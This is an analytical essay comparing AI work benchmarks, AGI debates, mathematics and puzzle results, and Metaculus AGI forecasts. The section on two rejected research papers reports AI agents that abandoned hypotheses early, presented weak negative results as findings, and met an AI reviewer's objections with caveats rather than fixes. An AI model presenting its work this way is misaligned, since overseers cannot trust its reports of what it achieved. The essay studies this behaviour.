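The launch tests of GPT-5 took place within a few weeks of each other, so progress in AI can't explain the difference.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the tasks | Professionals wrote them | Mostly projects that freelancers had done for clients |
| Usual result | One document, spreadsheet or presentation | Several files, such as videos, drawings and 3D models |
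| Average human time | About 7 hours | About 29 hours |
| Graders decide | Whose work is better | Whether a client would accept the AI's work as equal to the professional's |
| GPT-5, autumn 2025 | 39.0% | 1.7% |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

The kind of work probably matters most. GDPval consists mainly of research and writing, which language models do well. The Remote Labor Index leaves out content writing because AI could already do many of those projects, and most of what remains requires pictures, sound or 3D models. A test with equal numbers of tasks from each would have had a top score of about 39% in February 2026.

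RLI projects also have more parts than GDPval tasks, most of which require a single file. The apartment project requires at least 25, including images of three bathroom designs, six furniture layouts, a lighting plan, an electrical plan and a clean copy of the original floor plan. If a project has ten essential parts, and an AI has an independent 85% chance of getting each one right, it completes the whole project only about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰), even though an employer who looked at the parts separately would think it was doing quite well.

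Both tests provide all the information needed, so vague instructions are not to blame. Experts rated 89% of GDPval's requests as well specified, and RLI excluded projects with incomplete briefs. RLI does leave the design open. The apartment's owner asks for three different bathrooms without saying what they should look like, so the AI has to make choices that a client will like.

Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's prompts to 42% of their original length by leaving out details such as where to find particular figures in the reference files. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter prompts, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Office workers often get instructions this vague, so GDPval and the Remote Labor Index probably overstate how well a model would do the same kinds of work in an office.

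Grading by preference instead of acceptability seems to work against the AI on GDPval's tasks, because an AI can produce a usable report and still lose to an expert's better one. When experts reviewed GPT-5's losses, they rated only about 29% of the work as bad or worse. If the other 71% was usable, and so was everything in the 39% of comparisons that GPT-5 didn't lose, clients could have used about 0.39 + 0.61 × 0.71 = 82% of its work. Grading GDPval on usability would therefore have widened the gap between its results and those of the Remote Labor Index.

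Project length is a less convincing explanation. Brand and Burnham suggest that RLI scores are low partly because its projects take people longer, and GDPval win rates do fall as tasks get longer. But the Center for AI Safety found that success on RLI doesn't fall as projects take professionals longer, and may rise slightly. Models fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly, but finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. The Center therefore decided not to calculate a time horizon from RLI.

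A third benchmark, APEX-Agents from the company Mercor, provides some evidence about how AI performs in messy working conditions. Its tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law take an expert about two hours, and the AI has to find what it needs among files from unrelated projects. The top score in February 2026 was 30%, far below GDPval's 74%, even though the tasks are shorter and 90% of them need only a written answer. The irrelevant files may partly explain the gap, but Mercor also revised the tasks to make them harder for models.

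### The time it takes to check

Doing a task well does not save an employer much time if somebody has to check the result. Patwardhan and colleagues worked out the saving when an expert asks a model to do a task, reviews the result, and does the task from scratch if the model's work isn't good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w)H

M is the model's time, R is the expert's reviewing time, w is the model's win rate, and H is the time the expert would need without AI. On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, so the expected time per task with its help is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes. GPT-5 worked 90 times as fast as the expert, but using it made the expert only 1.12 times as fast.

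The last two rows of the table apply the same formula to higher scores, assuming the model's time and the reviewing time don't change.

| Model | Win rate | Expected time | Expert's speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 464 minutes | 0.87 times (slower) |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 360 minutes | 1.12 times |
| A model with today's best published score | 74% | 219 minutes | 1.8 times |
| A perfect model | 100% | 114 minutes | 3.6 times |

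Reviewing even a perfect model's work would take more than a quarter of the expert's time, because the expert wouldn't know it was perfect. Experts would probably review faster as they came to trust the model. The calculation is also slightly biased against AI, since employers check people's work too and the formula leaves that out.

Skipping the check saves far more time but lets through the worst mistakes. Reviewers classed about 3% of GPT-5's losses, or about one in 55 of all its tasks, as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. A win rate counts such a mistake the same as a slightly dull report, although an employer has to treat it as far more serious.

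### Tasks, jobs and the freelance market

Jobs also include work that neither test covers. GDPval leaves out communication between people, unwritten know-how, private data and a company's own software. RLI leaves out teamwork and any project that requires talking to the client. In both, the AI gets one set of instructions and delivers one set of files, without asking questions, getting feedback or writing a second draft. Producing good files this way would not be enough to keep a job for long.

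Brand and Burnham therefore expect AI systems that score high on these tests to change jobs before replacing them. People would spend less time producing work and more time delegating and checking it, as programmers already do. This seems right for jobs with many different duties. It is less reassuring for freelancers such as translators, who sell what these tests measure, a finished piece of work made from written instructions. Their clients can stop buying that work without having to dismiss anyone.

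Figures from Upwork fit this distinction. According to the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026), the company said AI was hurting demand for contracts of $500 or less, a range that includes more than half of RLI's projects. Advertised writing projects fell by 32% in 2025 and translation projects by 20%. In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects fell by 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. These figures don't show how much of the decline AI caused, since the whole market was shrinking and may have had other problems.

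Demand for some freelance work has grown. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, compares the growth of AI's abilities with the growth of the work in which people keep a comparative advantage. RLI can track only the growth of AI's abilities, because its 240 projects are fixed and include no new kinds of work that people take up.

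Employers have also begun to blame AI for layoffs. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count of more than 100,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026. The count depends on companies' own explanations, and a company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway or avoid mentioning AI when it was the real cause.

Neither benchmark shows clearly whether automation will arrive suddenly in particular occupations or gradually across many. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers of how AI performed on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from many occupations. They found mostly broad, continuous improvement, with little sign of abrupt jumps in narrow groups of tasks. Because the study covered only text-based tasks, the finding may not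 apply to the drawings and videos in RLI.

### Andrew Ng's working week

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (January 2026), the computer scientist Andrew Ng proposed the Turing-AGI test, which includes much of what these benchmarks leave out. The subject, either an AI or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and video-call software. A judge designs several days of work for the subject. The judge might, for example, train the subject as a call-centre operator, then have it take calls and give it feedback as it works. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

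Ng argued that most people expect AGI to do most or all knowledge work, so a test of AGI should examine that ability. His test is open-ended like Turing's, because the judge can choose any work that a remote employee could do. Developers have no published list of tasks to prepare for, as they do with the public part of GDPval. The judge can also see whether the subject learns from correction, for example by answering the first caller badly and the fiftieth well, which a single set of files couldn't reveal.

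Letting the judge choose the job also makes the result depend on the judge, as in a Turing test. An AI that passes as a call-centre operator has not shown that it can do accounts, and a judge might test only call-centre work. To support a claim about most knowledge work, testers would need many judges and a wide range of jobs. They would also need to give the human the same training as the AI and decide in advance how to compare their work.

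This test would be expensive. To estimate an AI's success rate to within ten percentage points, testers need about 96 trials. If each trial lasts three eight-hour days and one judge supervises an AI and a human worker side by side, the judges and workers would put in 96 × 24 × 2 = 4,608 hours. At $54 an hour, the average rate implied by GDPval's figures, their time would cost about $250,000 for each AI tested, not counting computing, the design of the jobs or people to play the customers. A large AI company could easily afford this, but there is no public record of anyone running the test.

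## The 2026 argument that human-level AI has arrived

Nobody has published results from Andrew Ng's test, but in February 2026 four academics argued in the journal *Nature* that there was already enough evidence to say that human-level AI exists. They were the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen (not the Bergen who helped run the San Diego experiments). In their commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, they counted GPT-4.5's pass in San Diego as evidence, but relied more on what models can do in mathematics, science and programming.

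### Breadth, depth and four things not required

Chen and his three colleagues started from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They then looked for breadth and depth. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes breadth as ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth as strong performance in them. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they set no exact threshold because they thought any would be arbitrary, and that none is needed for clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

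They also named four things that general intelligence does not require:

- Perfection. Nobody expects every physicist to equal Einstein.
- Universal ability. No person can do every cognitive task, and people can't control eight arms separately, as an octopus can.
- A human way of thinking. A machine might reach the same abilities by a different route.
- Superintelligence. No person has it, so we shouldn't demand it of a machine.

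These exclusions are reasonable, but they leave the starting definition ambiguous. It could mean the tasks that one typical adult can do, or the far larger set that at least one human can do, which includes composing a symphony and designing a dam. Chen evidently had a single person in mind, since he told Johnson that current models have general intelligence "insofar as individual humans" do.

OpenAI uses a more demanding definition. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* quotes the company's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". An AI that completes 16% of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects is far from meeting this definition. People who accept the same test results could therefore disagree about whether AGI has arrived because they define it differently.

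### Three levels of evidence

Johnson and ZDNet Korea both describe the three levels into which Chen and his colleagues sorted the evidence.

| Level | What it includes | Have current models reached it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turing-test | School exams, adequate conversation, simple reasoning | Yes |
| Expert | Olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problems in several fields, complex code, dozens of languages, practical tasks such as planning a trip | Yes |
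| Superhuman | Revolutionary discoveries, and consistently beating leading experts in many fields | No, but general intelligence doesn't require it |

According to Communications of the ACM, the Cambridge professor Sarah Dillon told a Royal Society meeting in October 2025 that passing a Turing test proves only that a machine can imitate some of a human's intellectual operations. Chen and his colleagues could accept this, because they combine evidence from many tests and don't treat any single one as decisive.

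That works best when the tests differ from one another. Olympiad problems, PhD-level questions and school exams all take a few hours at most and have answers an examiner can check. A model that does well on one will probably do well on the next for much the same reasons, so ten such results are weaker evidence of breadth than they seem. Results on paid work are more mixed, even for models that can pass these exams. In *Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark of 122 multi-step professional assignments, the best model passed 45.9%, according to Snorkel AI.

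### Their replies to objections

Critics of language models often call them "stochastic parrots", meaning they only recombine patterns from their training data. Chen and his colleagues answered that models solve unpublished mathematics problems, and that training on code improves their reasoning in other areas. They also complained that critics concede each success and then predict failure at the next step. The mathematics argument is their best reply, because a model can't copy a proof that nobody has written, and it has grown stronger since February.

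Another objection is that language models have no internal representation of the world. The four replied that having one only requires the ability to say what would happen if things were different. In their example, a model correctly predicts that a glass dropped on a tiled floor will break and a pillow won't. But that example is too easy, since people have written about broken glasses for centuries. A harder test would put the model in a world whose rules it has never read about.

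They answered the objection that intelligence needs a body by arguing that we would call an alien intelligent if it spoke to us only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, objected that they had changed their definition. He argued that their original definition covered almost all the cognitive tasks that humans can do, and that some of those involve moving about and handling things, so the alien might be intelligent without meeting their definition of *general* intelligence. Will Conner added that people who think a body matters usually have in mind the need to adapt to feedback from the world, and that Hawking did this all his life.

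They admitted that current models don't set their own goals, but compared them to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent even if it only answered questions. That seems right about intelligence in general, but it doesn't show that an oracle could do almost everything a person can, because some tasks, such as running a research project, consist largely of deciding what to do next.

Their reply on learning has a similar weakness. Models need far more examples than children do, but the four argued that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a single year. That is true of the finished player, but the speed of learning matters a great deal to an employer who needs someone to learn a new job within days.

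They pointed out that people, like models, have false memories and state them confidently. One Daily Nous commenter replied that a philosophy professor can say roughly where her knowledge ends, whereas a model's errors are "completely unpredictable". That is probably too strong, but the pattern of errors matters more than their number, because a listener can check the answers an expert is unsure of and trust the rest.

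All these replies depend on judging machines as we judge people. The four argued that we credit other people with general intelligence without looking inside their heads, and on much weaker evidence than we have for the models. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected, in another comment, that a large enough look-up table, such as Block's machine, would produce the same evidence.

Maudlin's other argument is better. When we infer from a person's answers that they are intelligent, part of our evidence is that a human brain produced those answers. A teenager who wins an olympiad medal can almost certainly learn a new board game in an afternoon, because in people the two abilities usually go together. We can't assume the same of a language model, so testers have to check each ability separately. One can accept this argument without accepting Maudlin's view that no output, however good, could by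 itself show that a machine is intelligent.

### What 76% of researchers doubted

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) published a report on the future of AI research in March 2025. In its survey of 475 people, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current AI approaches would produce AGI. ZDNet Korea and others have contrasted this figure with the Nature argument.

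AAAI's question covered all current approaches to AI, not only language models. It did not ask whether AGI already existed or when it would arrive, so someone who expected AGI in 2028 from a new way of learning would also have answered "unlikely". Landymore's *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions* describes the goal as general-purpose AI that "matches or surpasses human cognition", which could mean a higher standard than matching one typical adult.

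Still, the answers are some evidence about current systems. Most respondents thought scaling was unlikely to produce AGI, so they presumably didn't believe in early 2025 that it already had. According to The Decoder, the researchers behind the report thought that AI systems struggled with long-term planning, could not learn continuously and lacked a structured memory of past events. Later tests can check these specific doubts. But the survey predates GPT-5 and all the 2026 results below. Van der Weij also noted in a forum post that 67% of its respondents came from universities and only 19% from companies.

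Chen and his colleagues attributed the disagreement to vague definitions, fear of losing jobs and commercial interests. Vague definitions probably explain much of it. The other two are guesses about motives, and even if true, they wouldn't show that the researchers were wrong.

### Open problems in mathematics

The strongest evidence for the superhuman level comes from mathematics. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its research-level problems. In September 2026 the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version and that Epoch AI had declared the set saturated. Very few mathematicians could do as well across so many fields. But mathematicians already knew the answers, so a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can discover anything new.

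Unsolved problems are a better test of discovery. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) contains 68 open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, picked those he considered hardest and most interesting from the 652 still unsolved. A solution to any of the 68 would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. The model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step. It gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

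GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Astra found a counterexample to one statement for $218 and proved another for $247. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, it solved three more. Epoch AI spent over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per solution, because it also paid for 172 failed attempts at other problems.

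GPT-6 Astra's score of two out of 68 is better than it looks, because all the problems were unsolved when Epoch AI compiled the list. On the two it solved, it did better than every mathematician who had tried. A specialist given three days to solve one of these problems would almost certainly fail. Requiring proofs in Lean also lowers the score. When an OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem, its ordinary proof took 18 pages, while the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it had to derive a deep result missing from the Lean library.

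By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them among the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. The benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists these solutions but doesn't count the outside ones towards any model's score. That is sensible, because a company can announce its successes without saying how often it failed. In August, OpenAI claimed solutions to ten open problems with Lean proofs. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged trying other major problems without success, but that the company did not say how many. Ten solutions would be a success rate of 83% if it tried 12 problems in all, or 1% if it tried 1,000.

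SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that a mathematician still has to check that each Lean statement matches the original problem, and that none of the ten results had been peer reviewed. The same caution applies to a much bigger claim, that Anthropic's Claude was used to obtain a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) mentioned the claim in November in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, but had not yet examined the proof. If mathematicians confirm it, it will be hard to deny that AI has made a revolutionary discovery, at least in mathematics.

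### Puzzle games and laundry

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games with no stated rules or goal, so the player has to work out both by experimenting. It comes much closer to testing whether a model can understand an unfamiliar world than the question about the glass and the pillow does. People can solve every game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in September, at a cost of $26,000.

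That was with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects the model to the games and lets it carry forward notes it selects. With a different harness that used features designed by OpenAI, the model scored 99.9%. Constantin (2026) reported both figures in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. The 37-point gap shows how much the software matters, but her headline is too simple, because a harness can't solve a puzzle by itself.

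OpenAI had noticed the same thing with an earlier model. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company wrote that it was puzzled by the low scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it said had solved a longstanding problem in mathematics. No leading model had got past the first level of one game, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when OpenAI let it keep and compress its earlier reasoning.

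OpenAI has a fair point, since people don't lose their train of thought between moves. But a developer that changes the settings after seeing poor results may fit them to the test, and a common harness makes models easier to compare. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra has reached 100%, again only with a special harness.

The human standard also combines results from different people, so it can exceed what any one of them achieved. If ten people each solve a different one of ten games, together they have solved every game, though each person has solved only one. GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7% was below what people can do collectively, but we can't tell from it how far the model was from a typical player.

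Household work shows a more obvious weakness. In November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis had nine language models control a simulated humanoid robot. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, reports that all nine steered it perfectly through a warehouse, but none got any laundry into a washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models placed a total of five dishes in the rack. They had to write code to move the robot, and a person restricted to writing code might not manage the laundry either. In a separate experiment with real robotic arms, one of OpenAI's Astra models stood three bottles upright in 5 of 10 attempts. With better control software and no change to the model, it succeeded in 10 of 10.

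GPT-6 Astra took part in all four of the tests below.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra's result | Human comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath Erdős, fixed budget | 2 of 68 solved | Nobody had solved any of them |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 62.7% | People can solve every game |
| Agents' Last Exam | 42.6% passed | Tasks taken from professional work |
| Humanoid robot | 46.1 out of 100, with partial credit | Most adults can load a washing machine by hand |

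One system can therefore beat every expert at some mathematics problems and still do worse than an ordinary person at a puzzle game or doing laundry, at least with the software its testers gave it. *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the Nature commentary, argues that human-level intelligence consists of interrelated abilities, so the answer to the commentary's question is yes in one sense and no in another.

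Suppose a machine does better than 99% of people at six abilities out of ten, but better than only 5% at the other four. Its average percentile is (6 × 99 + 4 × 5) / 10 ≈ 61, so it counts as human-level if that means beating the typical person on average. If human-level instead means matching the typical person in at least nine abilities, the machine is three short of the nine required. Whether it qualifies depends more on which rule is used than on any small improvement in the machine.

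### Two rejected research papers

AI research is the skill that matters most to the argument that machines will soon design more powerful successors. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this skill by giving agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing for experiments. They could search the web, but the answers weren't online. One author from each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if for NeurIPS.

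Both reviewers rejected the agents' work, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and had begun with hypotheses much like the original authors'. But they dropped the most ambitious hypotheses after small, weak experiments and presented the negative results as findings. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

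Each agent could send its drafts to another AI agent for review. Over about fifteen rounds, that reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach, and they finished with more than half their budget for model use unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample, since an agent that succeeded half the time would fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, but they have not yet published results for newer models. They also did not give a human researcher the same six days. The result is evidence against the idea that AI already matches leading researchers at choosing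 what to investigate and knowing when to start again, but not against the claim that AI matches a typical adult, since most people would certainly fail too.

People who work on AI predicted this mixture poorly and underestimated how well the agents would handle the engineering. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, and the median estimate of the chance of an acceptable paper was 30%.

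### A rival view in Science

In August 2026 José Hernández-Orallo and six colleagues argued in *Science* that it is a mistake to measure AI by whether it can imitate, match or replace a human. Their article, *The next Turing tests*, proposes three other standpoints. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary from Cambridge, explains them. "Diversity" means asking whether a system's strengths and weaknesses suit a particular role. "Partnership" means asking whether working with AI makes people more capable or leads them to lose skills. "Systemicity" means asking whether a use of AI benefits society overall, including people who don't use it.

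Partnership with scientists suits uneven systems well. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested failed as independent researchers, but a scientist who chose the questions and stopped work on dead ends might find them excellent engineers. Their rejection scores don't measure how well they would do in that role. A study of partnership would have to compare what scientists achieve with and without the agents, and check, perhaps a year later, whether the scientists could still do the engineering themselves.

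Hernández-Orallo (2020) recalled arguing twenty years earlier that tests of intelligence should be "non-Boolean" and "factorial", which roughly means that they should give separate scores for different abilities instead of a single pass or fail.

Comparisons with people would still be needed under this proposal. A translator wants to know whether AI can replace her, even if she would prefer that researchers ask a different question. If an AI became better than human researchers at designing its successors, that would matter greatly whether or not anyone considered it a good partner.

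### Have the goalposts moved?

Defenders of the Nature argument often accuse critics of raising the standard whenever a machine meets it. Deni Ellis Béchard of Scientific American reports that a friend thinks most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike, or even superhuman. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people dismiss an ability as merely mechanical once a machine acquires it, as they did with chess after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

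This argument has some merit, since people did treat chess as a sign of intelligence, and many lost interest once a computer won. But they also had a good reason to change their minds. They had assumed that a machine would need general intelligence to win at chess, and Deep Blue won even though it could do nothing else.

The charge is unfair to critics who stated their objections in advance. Block, Kapor and Nilsson had all published theirs by 2005, so none of them needed to invent a harder standard after GPT-4.5 won its Turing-test games in San Diego.

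Supporters can also shift the standard in their favor. Requiring an AI to do almost all the cognitive tasks that humans can do is a lower bar if tasks that need a body are left out. Noema's earlier essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* claimed that AI had achieved generality, and compared the models of its day to ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC could run any kind of program in principle, but it wasn't good at most of the things we now use computers for.

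Some of these decisions now have financial consequences. Under an agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI revised in October 2025, an independent panel of experts must verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI, and some of Microsoft's rights depend on the panel's decision. The panel could avoid much of this dispute by publishing its list of tasks, human comparison group and permitted software before OpenAI makes the claim.

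## Metaculus's forecasts from weakly general AI to superintelligence

The forecasting site Metaculus published its own list of four tests for human-level AI in January 2020. Its users have since forecast when a single system will pass all four. Metaculus now calls such a system "weakly general AI". Users also forecast when a system will meet a stricter set of criteria, and how long it will take to get from weakly general AI to superintelligence.

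Each forecaster spreads probability over a range of possible dates, and Metaculus combines these forecasts. The median is the date with half the combined probability before it and half after it. The "middle half" leaves out the earliest and latest quarters of that probability.

### Four criteria for one system

The original wording is in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. One system has to be able to do all of the following:

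- Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner silver prize.
- Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which uses sentences with ambiguous pronouns.
- Reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
- Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

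Metaculus described these as easy for a typical college-educated person. That is generous, since three-quarters of students fall short of the SAT mark.

The system must also be "unified". For example, it should be able to explain how it solved an SAT problem or report its progress while it plays the game. This rule excludes a system made by tying together four specialised programs.

A developer can settle the question by demonstrating the system, or just by stating confidently and credibly that it could meet the criteria. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts vote. The official date is then the day someone first described the system publicly, even if the vote comes much later.

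### How language models beat the Winograd challenge

In the sentence "The piano wouldn't go through the door because it was too wide", people know at once that "it" means the piano. If "wide" is changed to "narrow", "it" means the door. The two sentences differ by only one word, so a program can't find the answer from grammar alone.

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of such pairs in the early 2010s as an alternative to the Turing test. He named it after Terry Winograd, who had used a similar example in the 1970s. A machine couldn't evade these questions by joking or changing the subject, and Levesque expected them to require common sense.

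Language models beat the test within a decade. In 2019 researchers wrote about 44,000 new problems, called WinoGrande, and trained a language model on them. The model then scored about 90% on Levesque's original set. Specially trained models later scored above 90% on WinoGrande too.

A score of 90% is less impressive than it sounds, because each question has only two possible answers. A model that knows 80% of the answers and guesses the rest will average 80% + 20%/2 = 90%. The training was a bigger problem for Levesque's idea. A model trained on tens of thousands of similar sentences can learn patterns in how people write them that may be of little use elsewhere. For example, it might link "wide" to the piano without being able to work out how to get a piano up a spiral staircase.

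As with chess, a machine succeeded without clearly having the broad ability people had expected it to need. Today's models may well have a good deal of common sense, but the evidence has to come from harder and more varied problems.

### Which criteria AI has already met

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, claimed that models had met three of the four criteria. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd challenge and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game.

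Mollick's list is roughly right about what the models can do but too generous about whether they meet the rules. OpenAI reported that GPT-3 scored just under 90% on the original Winograd set and 78% on WinoGrande, and GPT-4 reached 87.5% on WinoGrande. A newer model would very probably pass. GPT-4's SAT mathematics score of about 700 out of 800 was well above the 75th percentile, but outsiders can't check how many SAT exams were in its training data.

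The Turing test is the most doubtful of the three. GPT-4.5 passed in San Diego in five-minute games, mostly against judges who made small talk. Metaculus's administrators have interpreted the silver criterion as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, because judges in the Loebner contests had asked chatbots Winograd-type questions.

A 2023 forum post, *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, describes the format of the 2018 final. Four judges each questioned one program and one human for 25 minutes, then moved on to another pair. Each program faced 100 minutes of questioning in all and had to fool half the judges to win silver. The post rates this the hardest of Metaculus's four criteria for weakly general AI because it is the only one with an opponent. A judge who finds a weakness in a program can keep asking about it, whereas the SAT doesn't change in response to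 a student's mistakes.

The author also noticed that even a perfect program would sometimes lose by chance. If judges can't tell it from a person, each is fooled half the time, and the chance of fooling at least two out of four is 69%. A program that fools each judge only 30% of the time would still win silver in 35% of contests. So one contest couldn't show that a program passes "reliably", as Metaculus requires.

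GPT-5 won 59% of its fifteen-minute games in San Diego. At that rate, it would fool at least two of four judges 81% of the time. But Loebner's judges had more time, and the better-informed judges Metaculus has in mind would probably be fooled less often. No published test has settled whether GPT-5 would succeed under those conditions.

That leaves *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player explores an underground pyramid, collecting keys and avoiding traps. Points are rare, so a program that learns only from its score gets very little guidance. Specialised programs explored the whole first level years ago, but typically after a billion or more frames of practice. The 100 hours that Metaculus allows come to 21.6 million frames at 60 frames a second.

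A current model has a better chance because it already knows what keys and ladders are for. It may also have read a guide to the game, which the criteria don't clearly prohibit. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games suggest that it could work out what to do. But *Montezuma's Revenge* also requires precisely timed jumps, which those turn-based games don't test.

### Why the date moved later while models improved

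The forecast for weakly general AI has not moved steadily in either direction. The figures in the table come from successive versions of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), which had 1,523 forecasters in February 2025 and about 1,800 by October 2026.

| When people made the forecast | Median date | Middle half | Median wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2025 | 21 October 2027 | December 2025 to March 2032 | 32 months |
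| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | January 2026 to June 2030 | 20 months |
| Late October 2025 | 27 September 2027 | April 2026 to May 2031 | 23 months |
| Late July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | | 25 months |
| Late October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 | 10 months |

Between August 2025 and July 2026 the median date moved sixteen months later, although models improved greatly in that time. By late October 2026 it had moved almost a year earlier, perhaps partly because GPT-6 Astra was released in September.

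Part of the delay comes from the passage of time alone. In August 2025 forecasters gave a 25% chance that a qualifying system would appear before 9 January 2026. If none had appeared by then, the median of the remaining 75% would be the date by which the August forecast gave a 25% + 37.5% = 62.5% chance of a qualifying system. That date lay somewhere between April 2027 and June 2030, probably in 2028. Forecasters who learnt only that no system had qualified by 9 January should therefore have moved their median to about 2028, which is where it was in July.

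Better models should still have moved the date earlier, but for most of that year their effect wasn't strong enough. The most likely reason is that ability is no longer the main obstacle. The Loebner Prize has lapsed, so there is no annual event where a program could win silver. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), which depended on the defunct contest, opened in September 2021, and Metaculus closed it a month later with the result "Ambiguous". The question on weakly general AI remains open because it only requires a test of the same type, but somebody would have to organise one.

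The single-system rule adds to the difficulty, because Mollick's three successes belong to three different models. One trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it because of this rule and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The rule is a much smaller technical obstacle than in 2020, since one model can now read an exam page, hold a conversation and look at a game screen. But someone still has to take one model through all four tests.

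AI companies have little reason to show that their systems meet the question's criteria. They gain nothing commercially from a good score on a 1984 video game or on sentences that models mastered years ago, and a company may not want to advertise how well its product pretends to be human. The effort would be small, because a credible statement would be enough to resolve the question, but the benefit to a company that already claims to have solved open problems in mathematics is even smaller.

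The October 2026 forecast supports this explanation. A quarter of the probability lay before 23 September 2026, a date that had already passed. A past date was still possible because Metaculus backdates the answer to the first public description of the system. Forecasters apparently thought there was a reasonable chance that a qualifying system already existed but nobody had confirmed it yet, though some may not have updated old forecasts.

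The 2023 post shows that forecasters can also expect this milestone too early. At the time, they gave a 25% chance that a system would meet all four criteria by July 2024. The post called that hard to imagine, reporting that a couple of minutes of questions usually exposed a bot on the website Human or Not. Most players did worse, but the post was right to doubt the date.

### The stricter question

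Metaculus opened a second question in August 2020, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). It also asks for a single system that meets four criteria, but they are harder:

- Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which the participants can exchange text, images and audio files.
- Follow written instructions to assemble a complicated scale model of a car, using suitable robotic equipment.
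- Score at least 75% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and 90% on average.
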